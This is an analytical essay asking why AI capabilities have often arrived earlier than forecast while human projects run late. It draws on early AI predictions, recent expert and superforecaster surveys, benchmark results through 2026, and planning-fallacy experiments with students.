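# Why AI capabilities can arrive earlier than forecast while projects finish later than planned

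## Two kinds of forecast and the argument that separates them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research began as a field around the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and its founders soon began publishing dates for its milestones. Many of those dates passed with the milestones still far off. Over the past decade, forecasts have more often erred in the other direction, with AI systems doing things years before most forecasters expected. Meanwhile, people still finish their own projects later than they planned. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy: people underestimate how long their own task will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. It is one proposed explanation for the early AI researchers' promises. Whether it also helps predict when the next AI capability will arrive depends on what the forecaster is predicting.

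A *project schedule* is a forecast by a team, or its sponsor, of when the team will finish a task defined in advance. For example, John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, founded an AI project at Stanford in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec later described its goal as building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of the field's early forecasts written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, includes Moravec's description.

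A *capability-arrival forecast* is a forecast of when any AI system, built by anyone by any method, will first do a stated thing. The forecaster may have no laboratory or budget and may not know how it will be done. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made a similar distinction when they classified published AI predictions. A timeline prediction gives the date of a milestone, while a plan is a claim that someone who carries out certain steps will succeed. A project schedule is in effect a plan with a date attached.

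People apply "early" and "late" to both events and forecasts, with opposite meanings, so a prediction that came "too early" usually concerns an event that came late. It is safer to use the words only for events. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the capability arrived thirty years late. An example of an early arrival is the ability to give good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. Surveyed experts expected it in 2026, but the table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates its arrival to 2022.

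Most modern forecasts give a spread of dates, usually summarized by the median. For one person, the median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, asked when AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median forecast from the 17 people who answered was December 2035, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after August 2045.

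The wording of such a question matters as much as the date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) asked a looser version, whether AI would solve *or substantially assist in solving* one of the problems. It surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, who are people selected for an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). A proof that a mathematician found with substantial help from an AI system would count as an arrival under the LEAP wording but not under the Metaculus wording, which requires an AI "operating independently".

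### Simon's ten years

Simon gave his talk on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Allen Newell had contributed to the content, so the two published it jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Besides the chess champion, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics would take seriously. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces his stated grounds, which were recent developments and the speed of research in the field. A memoir in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* traces the chess forecast to a chess program that Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw had written at the RAND Corporation. The memoirist had read the articles about the program and laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

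This had the form of a capability-arrival forecast, because any computer could have fulfilled it. But Simon and Newell seem to have made it more the way people make a project schedule, by reasoning from their own program and the pace of the work around them.

Simon never abandoned his predictions. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), a short exchange of letters a year after Deep Blue's win, the computer scientist William Rapaport asks for a citation. Simon supplies it, calls the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and adds that he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because a computer did beat the champion but took four times as long as Simon had predicted.

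Other founders were just as hopeful. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would drive an "explosive development in science" by 1978. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But Muehlhauser, who collects these forecasts, also finds that later writers exaggerate the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Most early papers in the field gave no dates. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought computers with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away.

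Still, the best-known predicted dates were much too early. One explanation is that everything takes longer than people think. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this into a mock law in 1979: a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. His example was computer chess. People had predicted a champion machine in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. Muehlhauser had encountered a practical version of this argument, that people in the field have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

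As a general law, this predicts that AI milestones always come late, but some have come early. One example is MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for scoring AI systems) made up of competition mathematics. In 2021, forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on it by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A few such cases disprove the general law, but it could still be true that milestones usually come late.

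A rival explanation of the early failures does not require a general bias. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most visible early predictions underestimated the complexity of perception, common-sense reasoning and the software needed to reproduce them. At a 2006 conference, McCarthy looked back on Dartmouth and similarly said that AI had turned out to be harder than its founders thought. A bias in human planning would carry over from one problem to the next, whereas a misjudgement about the difficulty of perception or common sense is little evidence of how long some other problem will take.

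### The argument

The case against carrying lateness over from projects to capabilities has four premises.

1. The evidence for the planning fallacy concerns people forecasting their own defined tasks.
2. A capability arrives at the first success by anyone.
3. Compute, the computing power that people use to train or run AI systems, grows whatever one team does.
4. Methods unknown at the time of the forecast add routes to the capability.

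The conclusion is that lateness in projects gives no licence to expect lateness in capabilities.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1. Experiments that ask people when they will finish their own work measure only how people judge their own work. Extending the finding to an outsider's forecast of what a whole field will do requires a further argument.

A hypothetical case shows what premise 2 adds. Suppose five laboratories are trying to develop the same capability, and each plans to have it in two years. They actually take three, four, four, six and nine years, so all five projects finish late. But an outsider who forecast five years sees the capability arrive two years early, because it arrives when the first laboratory finishes.

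Compute behaves differently from a project because it comes from chip makers and data-centre builders serving many customers at once, not from a single AI team. Their projects can run late without stopping the growth of the total. Wilkes (1967), in *Computers Then and Now*, recalled that the first of the more ambitious electronic computers took much longer to complete than anyone had expected, yet computing as a whole grew explosively in those years. Many present-day forecasts rest on aggregates of this kind rather than on a list of remaining tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the routine, in which forecasters select an indicator, estimate its rate of change and solve for the date when it crosses a threshold.

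On premise 4, a forecaster can count only the routes that somebody has already thought of. A method invented later gives the field one more way to succeed. It could in principle delay success by drawing researchers away from an older approach that was about to work, but it would be odd to expect that.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had stated the core of premises 3 and 4 by 1963, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon wrote that prophecies about technology are more often than not far too conservative, for two reasons. People extend the present "along a straight line", though science and technology usually grow exponentially. They also base their predictions on past trends, so they cannot foresee what Shannon called "great and sudden mutations". For example, they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as fanciful.

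A straight-line forecast of exponential growth can be wrong by decades. Suppose computing power starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years, and a task needs 32 units. A forecaster who sees the first doubling and extends it as a straight line adds half a unit a year and predicts that the task will become possible 62 years after the start. If the doubling continues, the task becomes possible after 10 years.

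Shannon offered this as an observation about forecasters and gave no data for it. It also fits poorly with Simon, who erred in the opposite direction in those same years. Nor did it lead Shannon to expect everything soon. In the same article, he predicted "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, the rule-of-thumb approach that Simon and Newell favoured. He expected little that was spectacular from simulated nerve networks over a similar period, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all.

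### How far the conclusion reaches

The four premises remove a reason for expecting capabilities to arrive late, but they do not give a reason for expecting them early. If every team is stuck on the same obstacle, the first success has to wait until that obstacle is overcome, however many teams there are. Anyone with a computer could work on chess, and compute grew enormously, yet it still took forty years to produce a machine that could beat the world champion. Whether a capability arrives early also depends on what the forecaster had already allowed for. A forecaster who has accounted for rival laboratories, the growth of compute and the chance of new methods may have overestimated their effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a benchmark on which forecasters expected higher scores than AI systems achieved.

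A harder question is whether premise 1 divides the two kinds of forecast correctly. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, is a written debate from November 2023 between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasting. They debated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the AI company OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years; Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, gave 13; and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40.

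Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra then disagreed about how much to allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra and Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's timetable allowed very little for it, and Erdil would multiply any timeline, for AI or anything else, to lengthen it. Kokotajlo replied that the law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies when forecasters imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a trend. Nobody looks at a graph of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and halves its slope because things take longer than expected. Kokotajlo had found it easy to picture the event in 2025, but still applied the correction by doubling the wait and settled on 2027.

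Kokotajlo sorts forecasts by how the forecaster arrived at them, while premise 1 sorts them by whose task they concern. The two usually coincide, because teams plan their own work by imagining the steps. They differ in a case like Simon's, where the forecast covers any computer anywhere but the date seems to come from the forecaster's own research. Psychologists call it the inside view when a forecaster works from the details of the case and an imagined path to completion. If Kokotajlo is right, a capability forecast made this way can have a planner's optimism even though the forecaster isn't planning a project. The argument then applies only to dates based on a trend. The record of late projects is no reason to push those back, but it may be a good reason to push back a date based on imagining the remaining steps.

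In later comments on *AI Timelines*, one participant reported errors in both directions. AI performance on computer tasks that take a person a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as the participant expected. The participant had also expected that an off-the-shelf assistant worth using to book flights and restaurants would come first, but none had appeared.

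## How recent forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Memory is a poor record of what people expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each new AI feat by insisting that nobody ever denied it would happen, when they had denied it themselves. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. A fair test of whether capabilities arrive early therefore needs forecasts written down beforehand, with a date or probability.

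### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions on 172 questions about topics including AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

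Four of those questions were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. "Domain experts" are specialists in the subject of the question.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
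| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast that gave an event a 2.3% chance isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. But they are not independent evidence, because all four resulted from better language models, and a single misjudgement about language models could explain them all.

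The participants overestimated progress on two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

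The AI and climate experts both expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate, so the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

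Any company could have made hydrogen cheaper, yet progress was slower than expected. As with computer chess, letting anyone compete was not enough to make the advance arrive early.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group median did better than most individuals but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat. The result does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

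### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect AI to reach certain milestones. That year, 352 researchers gave estimates for 32 milestones. Scott Alexander scored the answers for Asterisk in 2023 and found no bias toward early or late dates. Six milestones had come before the median forecast date, and six had come after it or were overdue. The researchers' probabilities added up to about nine milestones by February 2023, and ten had happened, though deciding whether a milestone has happened takes some judgement.

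One way to check forecasts for a hidden bias is to shift all the dates and see whether accuracy improves. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long. So their dates were about right overall, although 0.21 is only a modest improvement on always answering 50%.

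In summer 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to 738 researchers, most of them new to the survey. This time Alexander counted nine early arrivals and no late ones. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. Any count made before the forecast dates have passed can include early arrivals but not late ones.

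The probabilities are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect at most about three such surprises among the 32 milestones. The judges ruled that ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

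Some of the error was about what AI could already do. The 2022 respondents expected AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but a system called Pluribus had done so in 2019.

Researchers forecast well in 2016 but badly in 2022. This may be because, as Alexander suspects, many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for a moderately difficult task, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because its stock answers happened to fit the tasks.

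Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes a third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 group's. But they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal later than the 2022 group had. They put this 22 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, or about 2045, compared with 2037 in the earlier survey. They put the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, or about 2050. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median for such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.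 Almost everyone underestimated it*.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers forecast that this was almost thirty years away. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, after about six weeks of work, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Members of the Lean community compiled it and confirmed that it passes.

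Leading mathematicians had not expected this either. A month earlier, Fields medalist Terence Tao had publicly estimated that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). His estimate was for humans and AI working together, so it was wrong regardless of how much of the proof was Alpöge's. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In it, Tim Santens described one result as something "I thought was complete science fiction".

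These proofs also mean the tally for 2016 is no longer balanced. The researchers had forecast publishable theorems for 2066. Alexander had to leave that milestone open in 2023, but it arrived about forty years early.

### The LEAP panel

The 2016 and 2022 surveys came before ChatGPT, which might explain their errors. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters began forecasting in the summer of 2025, so their errors need a different explanation.

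On LEAP's question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems, the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd, who joined the panel that August and expected faster progress than most, gave 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this sort of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

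Todd also forecast scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. Most other panellists expected lower scores. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI, the group behind the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The later scores may therefore not be on the version the panel had in mind. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* treats this as a general weakness of the record, since a revised benchmark does not always keep its old scale. The verdict still holds in this case because the 40% score came before the correction and was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

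Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. However, the sample was only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.

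The panel came closer on time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when a survey of the panel opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that more than seven months of 2026 remained.

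Ajeya Cotra, one of the three debaters in *AI Timelines*, had a similar experience after moving to METR. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured figure was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The estimate that prompted this revision was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is not enough on its own to show that the capability arrived early.

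### People who expected fast progress

The picture changes with people who already believed that AI was about to move quickly. Some 421 of them took part in a survey for 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It recruited mostly through its newsletter and through posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI helped to write up the results:

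| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
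| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. Respondents had some help on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% while the survey was open. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% within a year, but several months later most of LEAP's panellists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Both groups were forecasting the same benchmark, so its difficulty cannot explain why the AI Digest's respondents were right and LEAP's panellists were much too low.

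SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. The forecast score may have been nearly impossible to reach, because the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems even when their results were pooled.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an even faster course, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its writers, who include Kokotajlo, graded it in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the quantifiable measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, an event that the scenario places a year after its publication would happen after about eighteen months. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. Company valuations and AI's acceleration of AI research also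 lagged behind the scenario, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

Events can run well behind the *AI 2027* scenario and still come before its writers' median dates, so it is not a clear case of late arrival. The scenario follows what the writers thought was the single most likely course of events, and Todd points out that their median dates were later. In the scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers appears in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median date of 2030 for it.

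The gap between actual progress and the scenario's pace has since narrowed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote that they had underestimated how fast AI agents would improve at programming over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

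Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The calculation rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled, and METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. This is therefore much weaker evidence than a benchmark score, and it covers only one of the scenario's many measures.

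### Who was surprised, and by what

In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and for the most part only the leaders of AI companies had expected too much. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell inside the expected range and two were far too low. Todd attributes the errors mainly to not trusting the faster trend that began in 2024. Some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so this scoring, like all early scoring, could not yet record late arrivals. This does not affect the largest misses, where AI scores had already passed the levels forecast for 2030.

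Superforecasters also did poorly in the 2022 tournament, but they do not always expect slower progress than experts do. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. The error is small in months, but at the upper end the work took three times as long as promised, as in an overrunning project. It may in fact be one, because a company leader who predicts what AI will do next year is partly describing the company's own plans. Leaders also have investors to impress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of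 AI laboratories were warning about, so leaders overestimated progress and panellists underestimated it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record of bold public claims. Four of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 had missed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. The one that succeeded was that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. The site aims to grade the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful, and it marks a claim that came true a month late the same as one that never came true. Todd's more favorable verdict is compatible with this list if most of the forecasts missed by only a short time, though Musk's surely missed by more.

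The accuracy of forecasts depended as much on the subject matter as on the forecaster. In the 2016 survey, five of the six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple programs in Python. The same researchers predicted other milestones too early. Those overdue by 2023 included folding laundry, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds and handling telephone banking as well as a person.

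AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly all forecasters expected. The AI Digest's respondents expected about half the revenue that the companies took in. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that level by July. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have mostly been closer. Most forecasters expected little change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. But public concern about AI grew much less than the AI Digest's respondents expected.

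In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. The technical predictions mostly held up, including that text-prediction programs would turn into chatbots and then into agents, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo credits the technical successes to forecasters who took steadily rising graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. The capabilities that surprised most experts arrived roughly when these forecasters expected.

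## What the planning-fallacy studies measured

Premise 1, that the evidence for the planning fallacy concerns people forecasting their own tasks, fits the experiments fairly well. It is harder to reconcile with computer chess, the example Douglas Hofstadter chose for his law about lateness.

### The original account

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They observed that scientists and writers regularly expect to finish their projects sooner than they do, even when they have often missed earlier schedules. Engineers make the same mistake about repairs to power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people frequently underestimate how long work will take even when they face a penalty for doing so.

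Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information people use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author and plot of a new novel, while distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. Planners take the inside view when they think only about the details of their project. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out, such as how long similar projects usually lasted.

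The inside view makes plans look too easy because a plan can go wrong in many ways. Finishing on time is a *conjunctive event*, meaning that it happens only if several conditions are all met. Builders, for example, need the materials to arrive, the workers not to strike and the weather to hold. Suppose that ten independent problems could each delay a building, and each has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the building has about a 40% chance of being late even though each problem is unlikely. People have poor intuitions about such combined probabilities. When they add slack to a schedule, they usually add too little because they start from the original date and stay close to it, a habit that psychologists call anchoring.

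Kahneman and Tversky did not extend this account to every forecast of a date. They classed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an "essentially unique" prediction, because hardly any similar cases exist for comparison. This is a forecast of when a capability will arrive, since any laboratory could find the cure by any method, and they did not suggest that such events tend to come late. For uncertain quantities in general, the bias they described was overconfidence. When people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time. If a forecaster's range of dates is too narrow, the event can arrive before it as easily as after it.

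The planning fallacy also fits the founders of AI imperfectly, because it involves ignoring how similar projects turned out, and in 1957 nobody had finished a thinking machine. The closest comparison was other ambitious technology, such as the early electronic computers. Kahneman and Tversky thought that planners of a novel product could learn from such projects by comparing how far each went over budget, as a percentage.

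### Students predicting their own work

The best-known experiments came seventeen years later, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies of Canadian university students. In four of them, students predicted when they would finish their own tasks. The averages below cover only the students who finished before the researchers stopped checking.

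| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

For the thesis study, an interviewer phoned 37 students in their final term. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would finish, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The worst-case dates averaged 48.6 days away, a week less than the students actually took, and fewer than half of them finished by their own worst-case date. Four students had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger than the table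 shows. Even so, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77.

A thesis is an unusual task, and the students may have wanted to impress the interviewer. In the second study, 104 students each named some school work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their school work by the date they gave, but only 37% did. The researchers told some of the students that the purpose was to check how accurate people's predictions are. This made no difference, so the optimism was probably sincere.

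Most of the 62 students who had a deadline for their school work still met it. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. A record of met and missed deadlines would not show this underestimate.

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and past experience of any kind only 7%. Most of the students could remember missing an earlier prediction, but they blamed causes that were unlikely to recur. They were less likely to blame such causes when explaining why a friend had been late.

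In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. One group made predictions without prompting. A second group first recalled how close to a deadline they usually finished, but their predictions were still too optimistic. A third group also described how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by their predicted date.

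That removed the optimism but did not make the predictions more accurate. The third group's predictions were off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students who had no prompting, because some members had become too pessimistic. Correcting for lateness can therefore remove a group's average bias without making individual forecasts more reliable.

### Observers predicting other people's work

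The fifth study is the most relevant to AI forecasting. Buehler and colleagues recruited another 123 students and matched each with one of the 41 unprompted students from the computer study. Each observer knew the matched student's deadline and predicted finishing date. Some also read the student's thoughts about the assignment, some read the student's account of past work, and some read both.

The students doing the assignment predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days, but they took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days. They were not too optimistic, as the students were, but they were no more accurate, since they overestimated the time by 1.7 days and the students underestimated it by 1.3.

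Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past work when they wrote down their thoughts, compared with about 2% of the students. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The information they received explains only part of the difference, because observers who had read only the student's plans still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different aims, with the students thinking about how to do the task and the observers thinking about whether the plan was credible.

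Relying on the past also seems to have misled the observers. The students remembered finishing similar work about a day before the deadline, but they finished this assignment several days before it. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to predict too early a finish when somebody is slower than usual. If they are right, the direction of an observer's error depends on whether the work goes faster or slower than it did in the past, and work that has sped up will finish earlier than observers expect.

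Most people who forecast AI capabilities are observers in this sense. Superforecasters don't usually build language models, and researchers answering a survey about any system anywhere are mostly predicting other people's work. The planning studies therefore give no reason to expect these forecasters to be optimistic. Company leaders are different because they are partly predicting their own companies' work.

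The evidence about observers comes from only one study of an hour-long assignment with a fixed deadline, so it cannot show that people watching a whole technology are free of optimism. Most of the tournament participants who expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture were presumably observers too.

### Later studies

Researchers have since found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and office work. But *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes the date on which people finish a task from the time they spend working on it. People are more prone to underestimate the completion date, because it also depends on interruptions, competing commitments and procrastination. In the computer study, a task that needed about an hour of work took most of a week to finish.

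Much of the lateness in these experiments thus comes from things in a person's life other than the task. This makes the experiments a poor model of a whole field, where other people keep working when one person is interrupted or loses interest.

Wiese and colleagues also review attempts to reduce the bias. Dividing a task into smaller parts sometimes helps, but asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can make them even more optimistic. This fits Kokotajlo's view that Hofstadter's law applies when forecasters imagine a series of steps. In Wiese and colleagues' own four experiments, people asked to plan backwards from the finished task predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards.

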